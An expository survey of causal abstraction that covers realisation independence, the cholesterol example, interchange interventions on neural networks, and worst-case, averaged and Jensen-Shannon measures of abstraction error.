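# Measuring how far a high-level intervention's effect depends on its low-level realisation

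## What realisation independence requires, and how it can fail

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables and specifies how each depends on the others, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value. Most systems can be modelled at several levels of detail. We can describe a brain in terms of single neurons firing or in terms of intentions, and an artificial neural network in terms of its activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input) or a concept those numbers encode. Many different low-level states usually correspond to the same value of a high-level variable, meaning a variable in the coarser description, and each of these states is a realisation of that value. Causal claims about the high-level variable are unambiguous only if the effect of setting it doesn't depend on which realisation occurs, a condition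 called realisation independence. Real systems tend to meet this condition only roughly, and researchers have devised several ways to measure how far they fall short.

In the classic example, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and who recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease, while the other, HDL, prevents it. Diets that lower total cholesterol differ in the proportions of LDL and HDL, so experiments with them give different results. Spirtes and Scheines give two numerical versions of the example, which differ only in the risk of heart disease. "Disease 1" is a separate illness that HDL causes.

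| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | .4 | .1 | .2 |
| High | Low | Medium | .1 | .3 | .9 |
| Low | High | Medium | .8 | .3 | .2 |
| High | High | High | .3 | .8 | .9 |

In version 1, two mixes give a total cholesterol of Medium, and the risk of heart disease is .1 with one and .8 with the other. The population risk is about .48, given how common each kind of cholesterol is in the example, so setting the total to Medium can protect people or harm them. If asked for the effect of this intervention, Spirtes and Scheines would accept the whole range, an average over some prior belief about the mixes, or "can't tell". They object to a single number without a warning. A randomised trial of total cholesterol would produce such a number, since nothing in the trial would indicate that the result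 depended on how the experimenters had set the total.

In version 2, both mixes give a heart disease risk of .3, so setting total cholesterol to Medium has a single effect on heart disease. But the risk of Disease 1 is still .9 or .2, depending on the mix. A variable can therefore be realisation-independent for one outcome and not for another, and asking whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable makes little sense without specifying the outcome.

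Version 2 is also fragile. The two mixes agree because somebody chose the numbers that way, not because the structure of the example requires it. Methods for inferring causes from data commonly rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, i.e. that every statistical independence follows from the causal graph. Spirtes and Scheines had to weaken this assumption to allow their own example.

### The exact condition

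A precise statement of the requirement needs a definition of a causal model, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the usual one. A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. Given a context, the equations determine the values of the endogenous variables. An intervention replaces the equation of one or more variables with a constant and leaves the remaining equations unchanged.

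A system can have two such models, a detailed low-level model and a coarser high-level model, connected by two maps. The abstraction map, τ, sends each low-level state to the corresponding high-level state. For example, it sends HDL High with LDL Low to total Medium. The intervention map, ω, sends each low-level intervention to the high-level intervention it implements. For example, it sends "set HDL to High and LDL to Low" to "set the total to Medium".

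Write L(u, i) for the state in which the low-level model ends up in context u after intervention i, and H for the same thing in the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact description if, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i)),

where u′ is the high-level context that corresponds to u. The left side intervenes on the detailed system and then abstracts the result. The right side abstracts first, and then intervenes in the coarse model. Both routes have to arrive at the same place.

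Suppose two low-level interventions i and j implement the same high-level intervention, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Then H(u′, ω(i)) and H(u′, ω(j)) are the same state, so τ(L(u, i)) = τ(L(u, j)). The equation therefore requires realisation independence, meaning that in any given context, interventions with the same image under ω have the same high-level effect. In version 1 of the cholesterol example they don't, so no high-level model can satisfy the equation.

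Beckers and Halpern give a linear system in which the condition holds without depending on a coincidence in a single number. Many low-level causes X affect many low-level effects Y through a matrix of coefficients, and the high-level model keeps only the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. Infinitely many settings of the Xs have the same average. They all have the same effect on the average of the Ys provided every column of the matrix has the same sum, which means that a unit of any X contributes the same amount to the total of the Ys. If one column has a larger sum than the rest, raising that X and lowering another by the same amount raises the average of the Ys without changing the average of the Xs.

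Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition in 2017 and stated it for probability distributions over outcomes, not for single contexts. Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient distribution can then hide real differences. Suppose the outcome Y is 1 whenever a switch X and a coin U differ, and the high-level model lumps both positions of the switch into a single value. With a fair coin, Y is 1 half the time in either position, so the distributions match even though the two positions give opposite outcomes in each single context. If the coin is biased to land 1 nine times in ten, the distributions no longer match, because the probability that Y is 1 is .9 for one position and .1 for the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the condition to hold for every distribution over low-level contexts, which they prove equivalent to the context-by-context equation above.

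Two more ways of satisfying the condition trivially matter when judging a claim that a high-level model "abstracts" a system. One is to choose ω freely. Beckers and Halpern describe two models, one in which X₁ determines X₂ and one in which the two variables are unconnected, and show that each can count as an exact transformation of the other. This works if the unconnected model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, and ω pairs these with interventions on X₁ alone in the other model. Their remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention then implements a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level states it leaves open exactly onto the high-level states that the high-level intervention leaves open. By that rule, setting HDL to High and leaving LDL alone implements no high-level intervention, since the total could still be Medium or High.

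The other easy way to satisfy realisation independence is to forbid the interventions that violate it. Beckers and Halpern take three independent binary variables and a high-level model with two: Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Not intervening and setting X₃ to 0 both count as doing nothing at the high level. But if the three variables are fair coins, both Ys are 0 with probability 1/8 when nobody intervenes and 1/4 when X₃ is set to 0, so the condition fails. It holds if the only interventions allowed are those that include setting X₃ to 0. This restriction is legitimate, and Beckers and Halpern make it themselves, but it means that realisation independence is always relative to a chosen list of realisations.

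### Other statements of the requirement

The abstract invariance condition in Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) concerns only the low-level model and τ. It applies to the low-level equations for each cluster of variables that together make up one high-level variable. If τ sends two low-level states to the same high-level state, then under any given setting of the background variables, the equations must produce results that τ also sends to the same value, though the results may differ in detail. When this holds, a high-level model exists that agrees with the low-level one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question that τ can translate. The condition is demanding because it covers all such pairs of states, including pairs that never occur in practice, and applies to each mechanism separately, so a discrepancy in one mechanism counts as a violation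 even if a later mechanism would have cancelled it.

Xia and Bareinboim test the condition on a model in which LDL and HDL are each either high or low. High LDL together with low HDL causes heart disease, except that chance reverses the outcome one time in ten. Total cholesterol violates the condition because a middling total can mean high LDL and low HDL, with a risk of .9, or low LDL and high HDL, with a risk of .1. The difference, LDL minus HDL, satisfies the condition. It has the same value when both are low as when both are high, and in this model the risk is .1 in both cases.

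They warn that the difference works only because the model is so simple, and the table above supports this. In version 1, "both low" gives .4 and "both high" gives .3, so the difference fails too, but by .1, compared with .7 for the total. The exact condition counts both variables as failures, but anyone choosing between them for use in a clinic would want to know how far each one fails. This is the main reason to measure the departure instead of testing for it.

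Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, add a requirement that points the other way. In their simulated experiment, images go in and the activity of 100 neurons comes out. A horizontal bar in the image makes part of the population fire in a joint pulse with probability .8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fall into a 30 Hz rhythm with probability .8. They first group the images as finely as the effects demand, so that two images belong together exactly when they give the same distribution over neural responses. A coarser grouping of images counts as a "subsidiary cause" of a coarser grouping of responses if it passes a two-part test:

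1. All the finer groups inside one value of the cause give the same distribution over the effect.
2. Different values of the cause give different distributions over the effect.

"Contains a horizontal bar" passes as a cause of the pulse. "Contains a vertical bar" fails part 1, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability .8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. Chalupka and colleagues identify this with the ambiguous manipulations of Spirtes and Scheines. Part 2 rules out needless detail. Splitting "horizontal bar" into "horizontal with vertical" and "horizontal without vertical" would leave every effect well defined but would draw a distinction that makes no difference to the pulse. Abstract invariance has no counterpart to part 2, so a variable that distinguished every low-level state would pass it trivially. But the test is weaker than abstract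 invariance in one respect, because it compares distributions after averaging over hidden background variables, so the switch and the fair coin would pass part 1.

If an experimenter added or removed the vertical bar and kept the horizontal bar as it was, the pulse would not change. The effect is indefinite because Chalupka and colleagues treat the entire image as the thing one sets, which makes the horizontal bar part of the realisation. If the horizontal bar is held fixed, it is part of the context instead. The modeller chooses between these treatments, and the verdict on realisation independence can depend on that choice.

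Philosophers reached the same requirement through a dispute about mental causation, over whether an intention can still cause an action if some neural state is enough to produce it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, answer that causes are what make a difference. They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things pecks at a crimson one. The pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red, so the target's redness made the difference and its being crimson did not. List and Menzies call a high-level causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect still occurs in some of the closest possible worlds where the cause has a different realiser. One such world is enough, whatever happens in the others. Their account of causation separately requires the effect to occur in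 all the closest worlds where the cause is present. That comes nearer to realisation independence, but it covers only realisations close to the actual one, whereas abstract invariance applies however distant the realisation is.

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that a notion he names conditional irrelevance is central to whether upper-level explanations can stand on their own. Lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant if, given the value of the upper-level variable, it makes no further difference to the outcome. In version 2 of the cholesterol example, HDL and LDL have no further bearing on heart disease once the total is given. Conditional irrelevance relates a variable to the detail beneath it, and requires no second model or map between interventions. Woodward also asks to what extent, and in what respects, an explanation is autonomous, whereas the formal conditions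 are either met or not.

### Whether ordinary variables qualify

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, doubt that the variables people argue about in practice meet any such condition, however weak. A city can cut traffic on a road by setting a strict speed limit, which pushes drivers onto other roads, or get the same cut by offering more public transport, which does not. A household that agrees not to run the dishwasher this hour uses less electricity now, but whether it uses more later depends on if somebody washes up by hand or runs the machine in the evening.

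Their toy model has four variables, where X₁ determines Y₁ and Y₂ determines X₂. The macro-variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. To raise the average of the Xs by d, one can change X₁ by d + c and X₂ by d − c, for any c. Only X₁ affects a Y variable, so the average of the Ys changes by (d + c)/2, which can be any number, including zero. The apparent direction of causation also depends on which variables one can act on. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will report that the X average influences the Y average, while someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will report the reverse.

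The formal literature gives the doubt some support. Chalupka and colleagues note that almost none of all possible systems have subsidiary causes, which fits with the coincidence of numbers behind version 2. But "almost none" refers to systems with arbitrary probabilities, and the systems people care about are not arbitrary. They also take coarse, non-interacting subsidiary causes as a strong indicator of independent underlying physical mechanisms.

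Realisation independence need not hold exactly to be useful, and Woodward's talk of extent allows for this. If setting a variable has nearly the same effect however one does it, a claim about that effect is nearly true, which is enough for many purposes. But "nearly the same" has to be judged across some set of realisations. In the toy model, the spread of effects has no limit when c is unrestricted, but the two averages behave quite well when c is confined to a narrow range. So anyone claiming approximate realisation independence has to specify which realisations the claim covers and, if reporting an average, the probability of using each one (the intervention distribution).

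### Interchange interventions

In a neural network, the low-level model is completely known, and anyone with access to the activations can set them. But researchers have no list of realisations. Most combinations of activation values never arise when the network runs, so it is unclear which of them should count as realising a concept. The usual solution is to use values that the network itself produces. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing one part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input, the source.

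In a Boolean example small enough to check by hand, the inputs are three bits, A, B and C. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, S, which is 1 if A or B is 1, and its output is 1 if S and C are both 1. The network has four internal units: p copies A, q and r both copy B, and s copies C. Its output is 1 when s is 1 and either p is 1 or q and r are both 1. The network and the high-level model give the same output on all eight inputs.

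An alignment is a proposed pairing of high-level variables with parts of a network. Suppose one alignment says that the pair (p, q) carries S. To test it, we start with the base A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, for which S and the output are both 0, and copy in the values of p and q from a source for which S is 1. According to the high-level model, S is now 1 and C is still 1, so the output should be 1. Three combinations of A and B make S equal to 1, so there are three realisations to test.

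- A source with A = 1 and B = 0 puts (1, 0) into the pair, and the output is 1.
- A source with A = 1 and B = 1 puts in (1, 1), and the output is again 1.
- A source with A = 0 and B = 1 puts in (0, 1). The unit r still has the value 0 from the base, so the output is 0.

Here the base is the context, and the source supplies the realisation. The failure depends on both. With A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 as the base, r is 1, and all three sources give the output that the high-level model predicts, so a researcher who tried only that base would miss the failure. A researcher who pooled many pairs into a single success rate, the interchange intervention accuracy, would see a value below 100% but would not learn that every failure involved the same realisation.

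The network can also fail in a different way. Suppose the output ignored p and q and relied on other copies of A and B elsewhere in the network. With the original base, all three sources would now give 0, while the high-level model would predict 1 each time. The realisations would agree with one another, but under that alignment the high-level model would be wrong about all of them.

The cholesterol example also shows the difference between the two kinds of error. In version 2, a high-level model that puts the risk at .5 when the total is Medium is off by .2 for both mixes, and changing .5 to .3 fixes it. In version 1, suppose the two mixes are equally common among the people who carry out the intervention. A model that puts the risk at .45 is then right on average but off by .35 for every patient. Changing the number can't fix this, because any value closer to the risk for one mix is further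 from the risk for the other. The error can be removed only by replacing total cholesterol with a variable that distinguishes the two mixes.

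## Theory: abstraction error as a worst case and as an average

The .35 error that a model can make in predicting heart disease risk for one cholesterol mix is the gap between a single prediction and a single outcome. A realistic system has many realisations and contexts, and each combination has its own gap. Summarising how well a high-level model fits in one number requires combining these gaps. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several ways to do this, which differ mainly in where they average the gaps and where they take the largest. That choice determines how much a good score implies about any particular realisation.

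Their running example is a climate model by Chalupka and colleagues. The low-level model has two variables, a map of wind speeds and a map of sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific, and the wind affects the temperatures. The high-level model replaces the wind map with a variable C and the temperature map with a variable E, which have far fewer possible values than the maps. One value of E corresponds to El Niño, an unusual warming of part of the Pacific. Many different wind maps share each value of C, and these maps are the realisations of that value. Nobody can set the wind over the Pacific, but the intervention makes sense as a hypothetical. The high-level model that Chalupka and colleagues learned predicts E only approximately, which Beckers and colleagues consider normal in science, just as real gases obey the ideal gas law only approximately.

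Measuring a gap requires a metric d on the high-level states. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical states, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third state (the triangle inequality). Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of metric open because it depends on what the user cares about. If a model predicts both height and gender, one researcher may ignore errors about gender while another may ignore errors about height.

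In the notation of the previous section, the abstraction error of realisation i in context u is

e(u, i) = d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i))).

In the climate example, i sets a particular wind map, and e(u, i) is the distance between the value of E for the resulting temperature map and the value the high-level model predicts from C.

### The largest error

The strictest measure is the largest of these errors:

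worst-case distance = max over i and u of e(u, i).

Beckers and colleagues call the high-level model a τ-α approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α. The distance depends on which high-level context u′ is paired with each low-level context u, and they use the pairing that makes it smallest, both here and in the averages below. The distance is zero if and only if the high-level model is an exact abstraction.

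The worst-case distance between a model and a system also limits how far realisations can differ from one another. The bounds in this part and the next follow from the definitions by short derivations, and Beckers and colleagues do not state them as theorems.

Suppose the worst-case distance is at most α, and take two realisations of the same high-level intervention in the same context. The high-level model makes the same prediction for both. Each outcome lies within α of that prediction, so by the triangle inequality the two outcomes lie within 2α of each other. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. If the outcomes are 0 and 1 and the model predicts 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the outcomes are 2α apart.

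The same argument works in reverse. If two realisations have outcomes a distance D apart in one context, any single prediction is at least D/2 away from one of them. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) makes the qualitative point that no high-level model can be consistent with both, and the bound gives the minimum worst-case error. Only a different abstraction map or a shorter list of realisations can bring that error below D/2; rewriting the high-level model's equations can't.

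If D is the largest distance between the outcomes of any two realisations in a context, a model that predicts one of those outcomes is within D of all the others. So the best possible prediction for that context has a worst-case error between D/2 and D. If a model's error in that context is larger than D, realisation dependence can't explain all of it, and a better prediction would reduce the error.

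### Averages over contexts and realisations

A probabilistic causal model adds a probability P(u) for each context. Beckers and colleagues then replace the largest error over contexts with an expected error, but keep the maximum over low-level interventions:

context-average distance = max over i of Σ P(u) e(u, i), summing over u.

For the Pacific, this means averaging the high-level model's error for each wind map over everything else that affects the sea temperature, then taking the largest average. The distance is small only if this average is small for every realisation, however unlikely. If the distance is at most α, the outcomes of two realisations of the same intervention differ by at most 2α on average over contexts. But in a single context of probability q, the error for one realisation can be as large as α/q.

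Beckers and colleagues think even this is too strict for many purposes. One reason is that an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare low-level cases, as when physicists take the ideal gas law to apply only to gases in equilibrium. Another is that people often know their interventions only at the high level, because they can't observe the implementation. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry about superheating one corner and freezing the rest in a way that gives the right mean kinetic energy. That state is a realisation of "70°F", and both distances above give it as much weight as any other, but a heater with a fan that circulates the air will most likely spread the energy fairly evenly.

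An intervention distribution expresses this kind of knowledge. It gives the probability P(i | j) that the high-level intervention j happens by way of the low-level intervention i. In their definition, every realisation of j has a positive probability and everything else has probability zero. The corresponding measure is

full-average distance = max over j of Σ P(u) Σ P(i | j) e(u, i), summing over u and i.

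Only the maximum over high-level interventions remains. The superheated corner still contributes to the sum, but its error gets multiplied by a minute probability.

However, a bound on the full average gives a much weaker guarantee for any single realisation. Suppose the full-average distance is at most α and a realisation has probability p. That realisation contributes p times its own average error to the sum, and no other contribution is negative, so its average error over contexts is at most α/p. This bound is 2α for a realisation that occurs half the time, and a million times α for one that occurs once in a million interventions. Under most metrics, the second bound exceeds the largest possible distance, so it doesn't limit the error. For the error in a single context of probability q, the bound is weaker still, at α/(pq).

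Similarly, a low full-average distance rules out large differences between two realisations only if both are reasonably common. If the realisations have probabilities p and r, and their outcomes differ by D on average over contexts, they add at least D times the smaller of p and r to the full average.

The argument for averaging seems right as long as the probabilities describe how the intervention will really happen. But they depend on the procedure used to intervene, which can change. Removing the fan from the heater changes P(i | j), and so changes the full-average distance, even though the physics of the room stays the same. The worst-case distance doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use P(i | j).

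For some users the size of the average matters less than the chance of a serious mistake. Beckers and colleagues define a distance for them in the simpler case where both models have the same variables. For each intervention they take the probability of the contexts in which the two predictions differ by at least some threshold β, and then they take the largest such probability. They mention that the same can be done for abstractions but leave out the formulas for lack of space. Written out, one version is

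max over i of P(e(u, i) ≥ β),

where the probability is over contexts, and the version with an intervention distribution is

max over j of Σ P(i | j) P(e(u, i) ≥ β), summing over i.

If the version without an intervention distribution is at most δ, every realisation errs by β or more in at most a fraction δ of contexts. Any two realisations of the same intervention are then less than 2β apart in at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of contexts. With the intervention distribution, the same bound allows a realisation of probability p to err by β or more in up to a fraction δ/p of contexts, or in all of them if p ≤ δ. Neither version limits how far an error can exceed β.

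### One bad realisation in a hundred

Suppose a high-level intervention has 100 equally likely realisations. In every context, 99 of them have effect 0 and one has effect 1, and the high-level model predicts 0. The worst-case distance is 1. The full-average distance is .01, and so is the probability of an error of at least .5. The bad realisation has probability p = .01, so the bound α/p is .01/.01 = 1, which is exactly its error, and the guarantee for a rare realisation can therefore be as weak as the bound allows.

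Two other systems have the same full average. The first also has 100 equally likely contexts. Each realisation has effect 1 in one context, which is different for each realisation, and effect 0 in the others. In the second system, every realisation has effect .01 in every context. The model predicts 0 throughout.

| System | Worst case | Context average | Full average | Probability of an error of at least .5 |
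|---|---|---|---|---|
| One realisation fails in every context | 1 | 1 | .01 | .01 |
| Each realisation fails in one context in 100 | 1 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
| Every realisation is off by .01 everywhere | .01 | .01 | .01 | 0 |

(The last column uses the version with an intervention distribution.) In the bottom row, the realisations agree perfectly but the model has the wrong constant. In the top row, one way of carrying out the intervention always has the opposite effect to the one predicted. The full average is the same for both rows, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The context average does distinguish the top row from the middle one, where the error comes from specific combinations of realisation and context rather than from any one realisation.

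The measure also affects which model looks best. In the top row, changing the prediction from 0 to .5 halves the worst-case distance from 1 to .5, the lowest possible value because two realisations are 1 apart. But every realisation is now off by .5, so the full average rises fiftyfold and the probability of an error of at least .5 rises from .01 to 1. By both of these measures, the original prediction was far better. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on the use. A thermostat manufacturer would probably prefer the prediction of 0, while someone who has to plan for the one bad case would prefer .5.

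### Mixing the realisations before comparing

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, make the probabilities of realisations part of the abstraction itself. They do this with an intervention kernel, which assigns to each value of a high-level variable a probability distribution over settings of the low-level variables beneath it. Rubenstein and colleagues had dealt with absurd realisations by excluding them from the allowed interventions. Rischel and Weichwald point out that this can rule out an impossible case, such as heating a gas by giving one molecule an enormous speed, but can't represent some of the remaining cases as likelier than others. With a kernel, the modeller has to state those probabilities explicitly. A kernel restricted to diets with similar effects would give total cholesterol a lower error than one that allows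 any diet.

They compute the error as follows:

1. Choose a high-level intervention and draw a realisation from the kernel.
2. Run the low-level model with that realisation and translate the outcome into high-level terms. Doing this for all possible draws gives a distribution over high-level outcomes.
3. Measure how far this distribution is from the one that the high-level model predicts for the intervention.
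4. Take the largest such distance over all high-level interventions.

For step 3 they use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the outcome provides about how the coin landed. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The distance satisfies the triangle inequality.

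Beckers and colleagues measure an error for each realisation and then average the errors, whereas Rischel and Weichwald mix the outcomes of all the realisations and then measure one error. The order matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mixture. With the 100 realisations above, the mixture gives outcome 1 with probability .01. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the mixture and the high-level model's prediction is about .07 if the model predicts 0 with certainty, and zero if it predicts 1 with probability .01 and 0 otherwise.

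Under Rischel and Weichwald's definition, the error can be zero even when a high-level intervention covers low-level interventions with substantially different effects, although they write that they expect a large error in that case. If there are two equally likely realisations, one that always produces 0 and one that always produces 1, a high-level model that predicts a fair coin flip has an error of exactly zero. Under the full-average distance, where the high-level model has to make a definite prediction in each context, every prediction scores at least .5. A zero error in Rischel and Weichwald's sense therefore means that the high-level model gets the frequencies right for people who implement interventions according to the kernel. This doesn't establish realisation independence, though it may be all that a health ministry needs.

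The switch and coin example from the previous section, in which the outcome is 1 when the two differ, shows the same difference for contexts. Suppose the high-level model predicts that the outcome equals the coin. With a fair coin the distributions match, but the context-average distance is 1, because in one switch position the prediction is wrong whichever way the coin lands, and pairing the contexts differently only moves the failure to the other position. Beckers and colleagues state that this distance is zero exactly when the distributions match, but the example appears to show that it can be 1 when they match. They are also not quite consistent about when to average. Their formula for the full-average distance averages the individual errors, but their caption for the corresponding climate diagram describes a distance between the expectations of two distributions, which can be zero when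 the average error isn't.

Rischel and Weichwald also object to the metric on outcomes, because choosing one means deciding how important the high-level variables are before finding out whether they are any good. They add that someone who knows the intended use well enough to choose a metric could skip the comparison and score the model on that use. The Jensen-Shannon distance needs no such choice, but it doesn't take into account how far apart the outcomes are, a drawback they don't dwell on. If the model predicts 70°F with certainty and the room always reaches 71°F, the distance is 1, the same as if the room always reached 170°F. This is a serious limitation for measuring *how much* realisations differ. They do allow for alternatives that depend on a metric, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution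 into the other.

### The largest Jensen-Shannon error, and models that say almost nothing

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, build on an earlier measure of Rischel's that starts from low-level interventions and needs no kernel. For each low-level intervention it compares the distributions over high-level outcomes that the two models give. The error is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance:

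max over i of JS(τ(P(outcome | i)), P(high-level outcome | ω(i))).

They also take the largest value over different choices of cause and outcome variables. Errors from different realisations can't cancel, because each realisation is compared separately. In the example with 100 realisations, the error is 1 if the model predicts 0. If it predicts "1 with probability .01", which made the mixed error vanish, the error is still about .98.

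A companion measure in the same paper starts from high-level interventions and gives equal probability to all realisations of each one. Zennaro and colleagues remark that equal probabilities may be physically meaningless, and that this is why Rischel and Weichwald specify a kernel. They prove that the error measured from low-level interventions is never smaller than the error under equal probabilities. The gap can be nearly as large as the scale permits, as when the first error is .98 and the second is 0.

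Low error alone doesn't make a high-level model informative, however. In one of their examples, a laboratory has a model of smoking and lung cancer and considers replacing it with another laboratory's simpler model, in which smoking affects a general health variable. The error is about .385. If the laboratory instead used a model with one variable that has only one value, the error would be 0, because every low-level state maps to the same high-level state and the two distributions can't differ. As Zennaro and colleagues note, such a model carries no information. It also satisfies realisation independence for the same reason, and it gets a perfect score on every distance that Beckers and colleagues define. An error figure therefore means little unless the high-level model is required to make distinctions that matter.

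As a remedy, they propose measuring information loss as well. They translate the high-level prediction back into low-level terms, spreading its probability evenly over the low-level outcomes it covers, and compare the result with the low-level model's prediction. In a simulation, they chose an abstraction of a smoking model by minimising the largest Jensen-Shannon error. When they set smoking to 0, the probability that a health indicator equalled 1 was .607 by the low-level route and .600 by the high-level route. But when they replaced part of the low-level model with the abstraction to predict car accidents, the predicted probability was .256, while the correct value was .679. Choosing the abstraction to minimise information loss gave .427, which was closer but still poor, and the two probabilities for the health indicator moved apart, to .413 and .498.

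An algorithm that searches for abstractions tends to leave high-level values unused unless something prevents it. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, train an abstraction map to minimise the largest Jensen-Shannon error, with a penalty for leaving any high-level value unused. When they removed the penalty in one simulated scenario, the algorithm ignored some of the high-level values. The mean error fell slightly, from .72 to .68, well within the variation between runs, but the learned maps were significantly further from the correct ones, at a distance of 5.00 instead of 3.00.

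The worst-case error can also help bound differences in expected reward. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies decision problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. It replaces the Jensen-Shannon distance with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which limits the difference between expected values. The expected reward of a low-level action then differs from that of its high-level counterpart by at most the worst-case abstraction error plus a second term, the largest change in the reward distribution caused by translating rewards into high-level terms. In one of the paper's examples, two doses of a treatment both count as the single high-level action "treat". The expected reward of each dose is within the bound of the same prediction, so the two expected rewards can differ by at most twice the bound. This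 follows the same reasoning as the 2α argument, but the bound is in units of reward, which a decision-maker can use.

### Composing approximation with abstraction

People rarely abstract a system in one step. The textbook derivation of the ideal gas law, for example, first treats molecular collisions as frictionless and elastic, which is an approximation, and then replaces the kinetic energy of the molecules with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues work out how much error such sequences produce, which depends on the order of the steps.

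Proposition 5.1 covers abstraction followed by approximation. Let H be an exact abstraction of the low-level model L, and let H* be a model with the same variables as H whose predictions are always within α of those of H. Then H* is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L, because H reproduces the abstracted outcome exactly and H* is within α of H. Since H is exact, all realisations of an intervention give the same abstracted outcome, so the error doesn't depend on the choice of realisation and could be fixed by correcting a number in H*.

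Proposition 5.2 covers the opposite order. Let L be an idealised low-level model within α of the more accurate model L*, and let H be an exact abstraction of L. Then H is within kα of L*, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction map τ magnifies a difference between the outcomes of L and L*. The factor is needed because low-level and high-level distances have different scales. For example, if L and L* give temperatures of 70.49 and 70.51 and τ rounds to the nearest degree, the outcomes become 70 and 71, so a gap of 0.02 becomes 1 and k is 50. Realisations agree exactly in L, but in L* their high-level outcomes can be up to 2kα apart.

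Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction need not come from either of these two sequences. It can be seen as an exact abstraction plus a high-level approximation only if some exact high-level model exists. Their test for whether one exists begins with realisation independence, which must hold even across different low-level contexts if these share a high-level counterpart.

Realisation independence doesn't guarantee that an exact high-level model without causal loops exists. In one of their counterexamples, X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, and the high-level model groups X₁ and X₃ into Y₁ and keeps X₂ as Y₂. The grouping discards no detail, so every high-level intervention has exactly one realisation and realisation independence holds trivially. But Y₁ affects Y₂ through X₁, and Y₂ affects Y₁ through X₃, so any exact high-level model must contain a causal loop. A nonzero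 abstraction error can therefore occur even when there are no differences between realisations.

The other decomposition, an idealised low-level model plus an exact abstraction, is always available if each high-level variable summarises a separate group of low-level variables. Beckers and colleagues prove that one can then rewrite the low-level equations so that the high-level model is exact. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the rewriting changes the system, so the idealisation may not be a good one. When the groups overlap, there may be no idealisation. Beckers and colleagues give an example with three binary variables, A, B and C, where the high-level model records only whether A and B differ and whether B and C differ. Making this model exact for the interventions they allow would require A to depend on B and B to depend on A.

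When a model is abstracted repeatedly, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors from each step. Rischel and Weichwald set out to solve this problem, which they illustrate with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, that affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the influence of the first. They measure error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from a reference distribution. With both air conditioners set to 100, the two steps have divergences of .22 and .39, which add up to .61, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, while the final model makes this very unlikely. Rischel and Weichwald also show that the divergences of the individual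 steps can be arbitrarily small while the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of .2 and .22 and the total is .37, below their sum of .42. They prove that the error of a composite abstraction is always at most the sum of the errors of its parts. A modeller can therefore check each simplification against the previous model without going back to the most detailed one. The Wasserstein distance has the same property provided that the maps between levels never increase distances (a factor k of at most 1 in Proposition 5.2). But the guarantee concerns the error after mixing, so a chain of abstractions can have a total error of zero even when the realisations at the lowest level have opposite effects.

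### Estimating the error from samples

Later researchers have used both worst cases and averages. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) define a general abstraction error that lets one choose separately how to combine errors over distributions of contexts and over interventions. They report that earlier work usually fixed the distribution of contexts and took either an average or a maximum over interventions. Their method takes the worst case over context distributions and an average over interventions, so it accounts for shifts in context more thoroughly than for rare realisations.

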